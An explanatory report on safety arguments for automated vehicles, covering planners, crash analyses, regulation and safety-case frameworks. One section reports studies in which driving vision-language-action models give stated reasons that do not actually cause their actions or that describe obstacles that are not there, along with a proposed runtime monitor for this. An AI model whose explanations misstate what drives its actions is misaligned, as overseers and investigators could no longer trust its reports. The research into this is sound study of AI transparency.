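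*MARC* (2023) combines this kind of planning with multi-policy decisions. The software first simulates each policy against the predicted traffic and checks whether the result is safe. If a policy fails, the software replaces it with a fallback policy and simulates again. The second simulation also accounts for everywhere nearby road users could reach, a calculation similar to the one in online verification. A policy that looks risky can therefore stay in the comparison if it has a safe fallback.

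### What counts as a bad outcome?

All these methods need a definition of harm, and the school bus incidents in Austin showed that avoiding collisions isn't enough.

Rulebooks are one way to include the law. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rulebook as a set of rules in order of priority, and report using it on the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. A simple rulebook for the shuttle might be

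1. don't hit people
2. don't pass a school bus while its stop arm is out
3. stay in your lane
4. keep to the timetable.

To compare two outcomes, the planner starts with the highest rule and moves down only if both outcomes violate that rule equally. A late shuttle therefore can't make up for an illegal pass by saving time, whereas with a weighted score, saving enough time could outweigh the violation. The order can be partial, so engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules.

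A rulebook makes the priorities explicit, which helps a regulator inspect them. But it only ranks outcomes, so the planner still has to decide how much weight to give an outcome that probably won't happen. Someone also has to write down the rules that people expect the shuttle to follow, including the school bus rule, even though the shuttle may not need a list of situations.

Another option is to limit the probability of harm. In a chance-constrained problem, the planner looks for the plan with the highest reward among those whose probability of failure stays below a limit. The limit has to be very strict for a fleet. If 100 shuttles each pass 500 parked vehicles a day, a limit of one collision in a million passes would still allow one collision every 20 days on average.

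Ayton and Williams (2018) explain in *Vulcan* that the calculation is also hard. The planner can't treat each step separately, because the best action now depends on how much of the permitted risk the rest of the plan will use. Earlier algorithms needed strong simplifying rules or could handle only relatively small problems, with up to millions of states.

### How many futures are enough?

The rejection rule works only if the planner simulates the dangerous future. Suppose the planner draws 200 futures at random for each policy. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100, the planner will miss it in 13% of decisions (0.99²⁰⁰). If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the planner will miss it in 82% of decisions (0.999²⁰⁰). To find the event 95% of the time, the planner would need about 300 futures in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

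An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per parked van is too common to ignore. A shuttle that passes 100 parked vans a day would encounter it once every ten days, on average.

Repeating the decision five times a second helps because each round can draw new futures. Over two seconds the planner draws 2,000 futures, and the chance that every round misses the 1-in-1,000 event falls to about 14%. But the planner takes an average of five or six rounds, or about a second, to find the event, and the shuttle travels about 11 m in that time. After finding the event, the planner may also miss it in the next round and return to the faster policy, so the shuttle would keep slowing down and speeding up beside the van.

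These figures apply to purely random sampling. May Mobility says its software deliberately includes unlikely but dangerous actions, though the white paper doesn't explain how the software selects them.

### Searching for bad futures

Olson's group at Michigan studied the sampling problem with a wheeled robot that moves among pedestrians. In *Fast discovery of influential outcomes for risk-aware MPDM*, Mehta, Ferrer and Olson explain that random sampling is particularly poor at finding collisions because the simulated people try to avoid them. Only a few combinations of starting positions and speeds lead to a collision, and slightly different combinations may be harmless.

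The software searches for these combinations. It starts with a random future and finds the pedestrian who comes closest to the robot. It then changes that person's starting position and speed to make a collision more likely, and simulates the future again. If the new future has a higher probability times cost, the software keeps the change and continues from there. Otherwise it tries the next pedestrian. Multiplying by probability keeps the search from settling on high-cost but extremely unlikely futures.

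The robot then judges each policy by the worst value found and chooses the policy whose worst value is lowest. In simulation, 50 futures from this search were about as useful as 500 random ones. In a trial with the real robot, two people walked towards each other in front of it. The robot collided with someone in 3 of 20 runs with random sampling and in none of 20 runs with the search. If the two methods were equally good, all three collisions would fall in the random-sampling runs about 12% of the time, so the collision count alone is weak evidence. The simulations and the wider distances the robot kept from people make the result more convincing.

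Judging a policy by its single worst future ignores how many bad futures it could lead to. A policy with 100 ways to hit somebody gets the same score as a policy with one, if each way is equally likely and harmful. An average would count all 100, provided the sampling found them.

The search also has to finish in time. The robot made a new decision about every third of a second, which left time for 50 simulations on one processor core. In crowds of more than six people, the search did worse than random sampling because it could move only one person at a time.

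*Backprop-MPDM*, also by Mehta, Ferrer and Olson, speeds up the search with backpropagation, the technique used to train neural networks. The software works backwards through the simulated future to calculate how a small change in each person's starting state would affect the final cost, and can then adjust all the starting states at once. This let the robot compare ten policies in 0.3 seconds. With the older search, it could reliably compare only two, going straight ahead or stopping, so it often stopped needlessly. The older search did much better with ten policies when the researchers slowed the simulator down to give the search a full second, so a safety argument of this kind depends partly on the computer's speed.

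### Predicting what people will do

A planner can find only the dangers that its models of people can produce. In *Backprop-MPDM*, a simulated pedestrian could slow down or stop suddenly but could speed up by at most 0.6 m/s, so the search could not have found a case where a walking child breaks into a run.

Galceran and colleagues tested their predictions on 67 recorded movements of real vehicles. Once a vehicle had completed half of a manoeuvre, the software identified the manoeuvre correctly more than 85% of the time. It did poorly when less than 30% of the manoeuvre was complete, which is when a warning would be most useful. The simulations also generally assume that other drivers won't change their minds, so they can't predict that a driver will abandon a turn after starting it.

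A planner can partly guard against errors in its models by detecting when they don't fit. Galceran and colleagues' method compares a vehicle's recent movement with every modelled policy, and flags the vehicle as anomalous if none fits well or if the best match keeps changing. In a small demonstration, the software correctly flagged two bicycles and a bus making a wide turn, and accepted three ordinary cars. On the Tech Brew journey, May Mobility's van stopped when a vehicle ahead came to rest at an angle across both lanes. Olson said the software had almost certainly flagged the vehicle because its behaviour matched none of the models. This check helps when a vehicle is already behaving strangely, but it gives no warning of a driver who behaves normally until the last second.

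Newer planners combine prediction and decision more closely. *Multi-modal Integrated Prediction and Decision-making with Adaptive Interaction Modality Explorations* (2024) reports simulations in which other vehicles suddenly accelerated, turned or forced their way through. The planner gave way when one car sped up, and it resumed its own left turn once it predicted that another car was leaving the junction. These examples show that the planner can adapt to aggressive drivers, but they are too few to show how often it fails.

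### Analysing decisions before the system runs

Developers can also check the quality of decisions in advance. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, propose a five-step method called decision safety analysis. Engineers

1. identify the features of the surroundings that matter to the task
2. mark the points where the system must decide, and list its options
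3. combine each option with what is really there and what the system believes is there
4. judge whether each combination could cause harm
5. add safety requirements that prevent the harm or reduce it.

For a shuttle at a British roundabout, a relevant feature would be a cyclist coming from the right. The shuttle can enter the roundabout or wait. Entering in front of the cyclist is dangerous, but waiting can be dangerous too, if the shuttle brakes suddenly at an empty roundabout and the car behind runs into it.

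The main example is a robot that delivers packages inside a university building. As it approaches a blind corner with an object in its path, it can continue at the same speed, slow down, take another route, or stop. The table shows part of the analysis for continuing at the same speed.

| Is there a blind corner? | Does the robot believe there is? | Result of continuing at the same speed | Main response |
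|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hazardous: possible collision | Slow to 0.25 m/s and give audible and visible alerts |
| Yes | No | Hazardous | The building's management system enforces a lower speed |
| No | Yes | Safe, but only because of a planning error | The robot must not detect corners that aren't there |
| No | No | Correct | None needed |

The second row is the most valuable because a speed limit enforced by the building still works when the robot has no information about the corner, while better decision software can't help. The limit doesn't cover temporary blind corners, such as one created by a bag left beside a desk, so the engineers also require the robot to detect those.

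The analysis produced 32 safety requirements, three of them for the building. Osborne and colleagues compared this analysis with an established method that examines every step of the robot's task for possible deviations. The established method took 834 lines of analysis and found no further requirements for the robot. This suggests that concentrating on decisions saves work without missing much, but the same team carried out both analyses on a single robot in a controlled building. The decision-based method also relies on a complete description of the surroundings, which nobody can write for an open world. For example, if the engineers leave bags beside desks out of the description, the table of decisions won't cover them.

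Some developers can also prove that the decisions follow the rules. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and other computer scientists have developed verified rational agents, in which a separate program makes the high-level choices using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach, then checks whether the agent ever breaks a stated rule. If the shuttle's agent had ten yes-or-no beliefs, the checker would have to consider 1,024 combinations of them. It could prove, for example, that the agent never chooses to pass a school bus when it believes that the stop arm is out.

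This kind of proof is possible because the agent is small and its reasons are explicit, unlike those of a neural network that turns images into steering commands. The proof shows that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, but does not show whether those beliefs are true.

### A decision undone by perception

Conditions were good for night driving when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records a dry road with street lighting. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her.

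Each time the label changed, the software reset its tracking and lost the record of her earlier positions, according to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter summary of the investigation. This made each change more damaging than a wrong label alone. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software also didn't predict that she would cross, because she wasn't at a crosswalk.

About 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object. Moments later the lidar identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, and the software abandoned the plan. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 40 mph. If it brakes as the shuttle does, a car at that speed needs about 36 m to stop, a distance it covers in two seconds without braking. The software therefore had more than three seconds in which a correct prediction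 would have let the car stop in time.

The car didn't brake hard even then. Uber had disabled the emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the planner couldn't use them and the car only began to slow down gradually. The safety driver was supposed to intervene, but Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

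Uber's software was not a multi-policy planner, so the crash doesn't show that the method fails. May Mobility says that when its software can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, it simulates both. That would have helped in Tempe if the tracker had kept Herzberg's earlier positions, because they showed her moving across the road however the software classified her. But if the tracker had kept treating her as a new, stationary object, the planner could have simulated hundreds of futures in which she stood still, and maintaining speed would have looked safe in all of them.

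## Are decision-centred arguments gaining ground, and should they?

Regulators and researchers now pay more attention to how automated vehicles choose their actions. Britain plans to judge self-driving cars by whether they drive as a careful person would, and some new driving models produce a written reason for each manoeuvre. It is less clear that regulators give arguments about decisions more weight when approving a vehicle, or that these arguments could replace tests, proofs and design limits.

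### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which the Secretary of State for Transport must consult when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The Department for Transport published a draft in the June 2026 consultation *Automated vehicles*. The draft makes the standard of "careful and competent human drivers" the minimum and lists ten principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably.

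This standard is higher than that of the average human driver. When an earlier government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

The department also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but rejected it because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target and crash figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. The rule of three supports the point about trial size. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, so a company would need about 14 million miles without one to show that its vehicles do no worse. A pilot of 50 cars, each driving 30,000 miles a year, would take more than nine years to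 cover that distance.

### Why a standard of careful driving appeals

A standard of careful driving applies even to situations nobody has listed. A careful driver slows down wherever someone might be hidden, whether behind a van, a hedge or a carnival float.

It also suits the questions that people ask after a crash, because a fleet's collision rate can't show whether a particular car was at fault. An investigator can ask what the car had detected, what else it could have done, and whether a careful driver would have done the same. British law already judges human drivers this way, since it defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The department suggests that the principles could help to judge a vehicle's behaviour in a collision and inform decisions about sanctions.

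Participants in six public workshops that the department commissioned readily described careful driving in terms of behaviour, but often found the standard's phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, object that a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the overall standard. They also criticise the draft for not expressly covering data collection and monitoring.

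A more basic limit is that the principles cover what a vehicle does, not how it decides. Suppose the shuttle slows down beside a parked van. It may have simulated a child stepping out, or learned from human drivers who happened to slow down near white vans. An examiner would see the same behaviour in both cases, but only the first shuttle would reliably slow down beside a hedge that could also hide a child. The department left explainability out of the principles to deal with it elsewhere in the regulations. A learned system whose decisions nobody can inspect could therefore satisfy all ten principles.

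In practice, the British approach relies largely on test evidence that measures careful behaviour instead of crashes. The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves correctly, the whole fleet will be at least as safe as careful drivers. Rare faults could make that assumption false. Cruise's robotaxi might have passed many such tests before it dragged a pedestrian, because the fault appeared only after an unusual collision. The Act also requires the government to report every year on the fleet's performance, which would test the assumption after deployment.

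The principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the date given in CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament must still approve the final version. techUK supports using behaviours instead of numerical targets. It represents technology companies, which would have to meet any target, so its support is weak evidence that behaviours are the better measure.

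### An attentive driver as the yardstick

Applying the standard requires working out what a careful driver would have done. One way is to use a reference model, a simulated driver who always watches the road and has a set reaction time and braking strength. Testers put the model in the same situation as the automated vehicle and compare the results. The department reports that one operator compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets tired or distracted.

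Suppose the reference driver is travelling at 40 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If a child steps out 16 m ahead, this driver hits her at 29 km/h. The shuttle, at the same speed, starts braking after half a second and stops in 15.8 m, so it does better than the reference driver.

But a careful driver might have passed the van at 30 km/h. At that speed, even someone who takes a second to react stops in about 14 m. A comparison that begins when the child appears therefore counts the shuttle's quick reactions but ignores its choice of speed. Judging the whole decision would also require the model to include a rule for how fast a careful driver approaches a parked van, which is much harder to agree on than a reaction time.

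Other authorities judge automated vehicles against human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment of automated lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner. In Britain, the agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, which they intend to use first for commercial pilot schemes. The British framework resembles the Michigan researchers' test of 14 driving skills.

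The British draft also says that any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, but a reference model doesn't need that figure because it is applied to one situation at a time.

### Cars that write down their reasons

Vision-language-action models could give a more direct view of the decision. They take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path. A model might output "slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", then a path that slows the car. If the stated reason actually determined the path, an investigator could read why the car acted.

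*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The researchers trained it on 700,000 video segments labelled with a driving decision and its causes. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, they compared it with the same model trained to produce only a path. The version that also produced reasons left the road in 11% of scenarios, against 17%. It had close encounters in 3%, against 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers counted departures from the road and only the close encounters for which the car was responsible, the two versions drove almost the same distance between events (0.87 km and 0.86 km).

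NVIDIA also measured whether the model's stated reasons match its actions. Its software translates the planned path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended action from the text. The two count as consistent only if they match in both speed and steering. A small version of the model scored 0.62 for consistency after its initial training. When the researchers then rewarded it only for good reasoning, its reasoning score, assigned by a second AI model, rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85.

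The higher score shows that developers can train a model to make its text and path agree, but not that the text caused the path. A model could choose its path directly from the images and add a matching explanation. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some designs the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

### Do the reasons cause the actions?

Researchers can test this by changing the text and leaving everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did so with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and measured how far the planned path moved on average. They subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning, to isolate the effect of changing the meaning. For comparison, they also blanked out the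 cameras.

| Model | Stated left or right matched the path | Path moved when the meaning changed | Path moved when the text was removed | Path moved when the cameras were blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes | 0.01–0.20 m | 0.45 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | too few cases | 0.11 m at most | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 0.07–0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 0.48–0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

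AutoVLA's text nearly always matches its path, but changing the text's meaning affects the path less than deleting the text does. An investigator who checked only whether the text and path agree would trust AutoVLA's explanations too much. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, the path responds to the text's meaning, but the stated direction matches the path no more often than a coin toss would.

The left-or-right test probably scores the Alpamayo models too low. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. Their Alpamayo examples are small nudges around obstacles, and on a bend the curve of the road may move the car further sideways than the nudge does. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that many were turns and therefore easier to classify. The test of changed meanings doesn't have this problem, because it compares two paths in the same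 scene.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 in *VLADriveBench*. They inserted text about a car ahead while the model drove along an empty simulated road. After 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 m less than normal, so it had clearly acted on the text. Another model, ORION, also reacted to inserted text, but not to its meaning. Shuffling the words made no difference, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed the car almost twice as much as a coherent explanation did. Yet ORION had the best agreement between text and action of the three models they tested.

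The two studies are compatible. Alpamayo 1.5 had not trained on the simulator's artificial images, so it may have relied on text more than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. In the real scenes that Manalu and colleagues used, changing the meaning of the text had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. The text therefore appears to be one cause of the path, but probably not the main one.

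For safety, the reasons a model states must also be true, because a false reason can still affect how the car drives. On another simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time, so the false text had apparently been keeping the car stuck.

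A model can also drive better without giving better reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo in 200 scenes before and after its final training. The planned paths often improved even where the explanations stayed the same or got worse. They argue that an explanation must agree with the path, and that each of its steps must also follow from the scene and from the step before. They trained a model to meet this stricter test, and it responded 1.6 times as well as an existing leading model to rare, artificially edited situations. That is encouraging, but the training still rewards explanations that look consistent, and they acknowledge that this consistency can't prove what caused the action.

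In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affect the car. For instance, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, while a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well did not plan better paths when the scene changed, although with so few models the study could have detected only a fairly strong relationship.

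*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines whether a runtime monitor could compare the text with the planned path as the car drives. This could catch a car that writes "stop" while planning to accelerate, but it would miss a false explanation that happened to match the path.

### Explicit planners have a better claim

An explicit planner, such as May Mobility's, compares predicted futures and picks a policy by a stated rule, so a complete log of the comparison records why it chose that policy. After a crash, an investigator could rerun the decision with one input changed and see whether the choice changed. The log would describe the decision accurately even if the predictions in it were poor.

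It is unclear whether the industry is moving towards such planners. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a shift from separate perception, prediction and planning to end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into motion. Sifakis sees a gradual move the other way, towards modular designs. Neither counts vehicles or companies to support the claim, and both favour the kind of system they say is gaining ground. If *Alpamayo-R1* is right, decisions are becoming harder to inspect just as regulators take more interest in them.

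The case for explicit planners also comes partly from companies that sell them. May Mobility's argument that nobody can train a response to every situation, for example, is not evidence that its own vehicles respond better. None of the studies of reasoning models compares them with an explicit planner. A fair comparison would test both with the same sensor data and traffic, then count collisions and needless stops.

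A driverless record would be even more convincing. Given the human rate of airbag-deployment crashes in Waymo's comparison, about 1.9 million driverless miles without one would show, with 95% confidence, that a company's vehicles have fewer of these crashes than human drivers. A modest fleet could drive that far. But such a record, like Waymo's own, would show only that the vehicle as a whole is safe, not that its planner is the reason.

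### More scrutiny, but not a replacement

Autonomous systems' decisions appear to be receiving more scrutiny. Within about a year, researchers at KAIST, Uber, Stanford and elsewhere have tested whether driving models act on the reasons they give, and the British government has drafted a standard based on how a careful person drives.

The evidence that decision-centred arguments carry more weight in approvals is much weaker. If Parliament approves the British principles, an applicant will have to show that the vehicle drives carefully, but not that it compares its options or follows a sound rule. A good explanation will not count towards any of the ten principles. The vehicle's decisions will matter more, but an applicant will still be able to support them with test results alone.

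Nothing suggests that decision-centred arguments are replacing the others. Britain's principles will work alongside a proposed United Nations regulation on automated driving, which also uses the standard of a competent and careful driver. The regulation would still require manufacturers to provide a safety case, an evaluation of their test methods and a system for managing safety. If adopted, it should take effect in early 2027.

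Decision-centred arguments deserve more weight when the recorded reasons actually produce the action and developers have measured the quality of the inputs. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the shuttle's sensors miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million, its developer would need three million encounters without a miss. If the shuttle meets ten pedestrians per mile, that takes 300,000 miles, far fewer than the 275 million needed to test its death rate directly. The developer would also need an independent record of which pedestrians were there, and the encounters would have to include children who step out from behind vans.

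## How do developers and regulators combine the four arguments?

Developers combine the four arguments in one safety case, using each to support a different claim. For example, a speed limiter reduces the braking that a proof has to rely on, but it isn't evidence that the brakes work in the rain.

### A claim tree for the shuttle

Suppose the developer claims that the shuttle is acceptably safe when it passes parked vehicles on its route, on dry or wet roads. It could divide this into four smaller claims:

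1. Beside mapped parking bays, the shuttle never exceeds 20 km/h. This rests on design, because the driving software can't override the speed limiter.
2. From 20 km/h, the shuttle stops within 7.9 m once a child comes into view. This rests on a proof, which assumes that the shuttle starts braking within 0.5 s and then slows by at least 3 m/s².
3. The shuttle slows down further wherever somebody could step out less than 7.9 m ahead. This rests on an analysis of its decisions, which sets a speed of 15 km/h if a person could appear 5 m ahead and 8 km/h if a person could appear 2 m ahead.
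4. The real shuttle meets the assumptions behind the other three claims. This rests on tests of the limiter, brakes and sensors.

The proof applies only at speeds that the limiter enforces, and the planner uses the same braking formula to decide how far to slow down. The proof also reduces the amount of testing, because the developer has to establish only a few numbers, such as the braking rate on a wet road, instead of trying many combinations of speed, distance and road surface.

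Dividing the claim can also make rare events testable. Suppose a child steps out close to the shuttle once in 100,000 passes, and the shuttle detects her too late in one of every 1,000 such cases. It then hits a child once in 100 million passes. The developer would need 300 million passes without a collision to show this directly. To support the two figures separately, it would need about 3,000 staged trials without a late detection, plus a few million passes to count how often children step out, and cameras on ordinary buses could do that counting.

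Multiplying the two figures is valid only if late detections are no more common when children tend to step out. If half the children step out at dusk, when the shuttle detects one in 50 too late, it hits a child about once in 9.5 million passes. For 100 shuttles that each pass 500 parked vehicles a day, that means a collision about every six months instead of every five and a half years.

### Which weaknesses survive?

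On ice, the proof's braking assumption is false, but the speed limiter partly compensates because a collision at low speed is much milder. The limiter also restrains a planner that wrongly decides to speed up. Tests can reveal that worn brakes no longer match the model in the proof.

Perception is a weak point in three of the four claims. The proof assumes that the shuttle detects the child promptly, the planner needs information about where people might be, and the testers can stage only the kinds of pedestrian they think of. If the software misclassifies a child in a Halloween costume as a bin, none of these three claims ensures her safety. The limiter still works because it relies on a map, but it only makes the collision less severe.

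All four claims also assume that the danger beside a parked vehicle is a person stepping into the road. If a school bus had its stop arm out, the shuttle could drive past at 20 km/h, ready to stop for anyone who appeared. That would break the law, even though every claim in the tree would be true. Better tests or a tighter proof of the same claims wouldn't reveal the problem, because the tree has no claim about school buses.

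### Four frameworks

Published frameworks help developers find such omissions. UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, lists topics that the safety case for an autonomous product must address. Koopman led the original drafting. Some topics are mandatory, but developers can leave out others if they explain why those topics don't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment and a set of safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds once the system is in use. For the shuttle, one indicator could be the share of pedestrians that it detects too late. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology, a number of test miles or an acceptable level of risk.

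The University of York's method, SACE, has eight stages and 31 activities. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then gives separate arguments for operation inside and outside the system's defined conditions. This exposes another gap in the shuttle's tree, which has no claim about what happens if snow starts falling halfway along the route.

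Engineers identify hazardous scenarios within the defined conditions and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must handle those scenarios. They then turn the concept into requirements for each level of the design. They also analyse the system's decisions, much as Osborne and colleagues did for their delivery robot. Engineers must also justify trusting the results of the process, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. The safety process that SACE builds on includes a continuing search for common-cause failures.

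Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work done before deployment and to a single autonomous system, so it could miss fleet-wide problems such as Waymo's backlog of remote requests in San Francisco. They also take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework builds on UL 4600 and offers arguments that developers can adapt. To support its claims about safety culture and feedback, the shuttle's developer would have to show who reads near-miss reports and who has the authority to ground the fleet.

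Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, focuses on the quality of the reasoning. Engineers build the argument from a few standard types of step, make the steps deductive where they can, and record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the shuttle's second claim is that wet leaves might reduce braking below 3 m/s². The engineers could answer it with braking trials on leaves, lower the speed, or record it as a remaining doubt that somebody has to accept. A defeater can have its own defeater. For example, the trials might have used fresh leaves, although rotting ones are more slippery.

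Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety argument to be strong enough that no credible new information would change the decision, but engineers can apply this standard only to the doubts they think of. None of the four frameworks sets an acceptable level of risk, so two developers could follow the same framework and release vehicles that differ greatly in safety.

### Waymo, Aurora and NVIDIA

Favaro and colleagues explain that Waymo's safety case covers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. Before releasing new software, Waymo checks it against acceptance criteria that include its predicted collision risk and how well it avoids collisions in staged conflicts. The company compares the software's performance in those conflicts with that of NIEON, a simulated driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger.

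This approach relies most on test evidence. A new version has few road miles, so the company must rely heavily on simulation before release and can use the version's crash record only afterwards, to check the prediction. The version that Waymo recalled over school buses had presumably met the release criteria. If so, either the criteria didn't cover its behaviour around school buses or the tests missed the problem.

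Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, organises its safety case around five claims. Its vehicles should be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events. The company itself should be trustworthy.

A motorway lorry can't rely on low speed as the shuttle does. At 65 mph, with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 120 m to stop. Its safety case therefore has to depend heavily on the claim of proficiency, and tests are probably the main support for that claim. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* lists simulations, closed-course tests and road data among the evidence, alongside engineering analyses.

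The engineering firm Edge Case audited Aurora's safety case over three months, and Aurora announced the result in June 2026. The auditors examined the safety case's overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence. They compared Aurora's documents with NHTSA guidance and industry standards, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. They found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

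This finding is about the safety case and doesn't establish how often the lorries will crash. A sample can also miss serious flaws. If 5% of the evidence were faulty, a random sample of 30 items would contain no faulty ones about 21% of the time.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. According to Trucknews, Aurora said he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. The link weakens the claim that the audit was independent, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. Edge Case also has a professional interest in this kind of document, because Wagner and Carlan developed their framework there. The audit would be more convincing if a regulator had chosen the firm.

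NVIDIA supplies technology to other manufacturers. Its Halos SAFE, presented in Berlin in autumn 2026, is a set of tools and procedures for gathering evidence. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* describes how Halos SAFE connects simulation, software and hardware tests, road trials and the monitoring of vehicles in service. Halos SAFE is not a certification, and using it doesn't guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

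Like Butler and Finelli, NVIDIA argues that real-world testing alone can't demonstrate a very low failure rate. Much of the test evidence therefore has to come from simulation, so the argument depends on how well the simulator reproduces real driving conditions.

Motor1 names Mercedes, Volvo and JLR among the manufacturers involved. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but an error in one can affect every manufacturer that uses it. If several manufacturers used the same simulator and it gave wet roads too much grip, all of them would overestimate how well their vehicles brake in the wet.

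### What approval requires

The legal position in December 2026 varied widely.

| Jurisdiction or rule | Permission for driverless use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type approval of the driving system, plus national rules on its use | In force since 2022, with a limit on numbers for most uses |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Type approval that other participating countries recognise | Adopted in June 2026, expected to take effect in January 2027 |
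| Britain | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Full system planned for 2027, with permits for pilots before then |
| United States | No general federal approval, and state rules that vary | Federal performance requirements still in development |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated parking. The shuttle would fit the fixed-route category. Its manufacturer would have to pass tests and submit documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The documents describe the safety concept, the fallback when something fails, and the choice of normal, critical and failure scenarios. The manufacturer would also need a safety management system and would have to report on how the shuttle performs in use.

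The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A manufacturer can't use road deaths to show, before approval, that its vehicle avoids this risk. For most uses, EU rules limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles in their first year, they would cover 75 million miles, about a quarter of the distance RAND calculated for deaths. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on other evidence, and the registration limit reduces the harm if that evidence is misleading.

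The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking systems. It caps their speed at 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. A car that brakes as the shuttle does on a dry road needs about 10 m to stop from 30 km/h, so it would have to go slower wherever a person could appear closer than that. The regulation combines safety by design with testing, since the manufacturer must set the top speed according to the parking area and test the system with people who are hidden at first.

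On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the regulation that Britain's consultation had treated as a proposal. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. The adopted version keeps the safety case and the competent-driver standard. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also have their safety management systems audited, monitor their vehicles in service and fit a recorder for safety data.

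According to the forum's session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a fixed test. But officials have to judge a long argument, and those in different countries may reach different conclusions. Because participating countries recognise each other's approvals, a weak assessment in one country could affect the rest. The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

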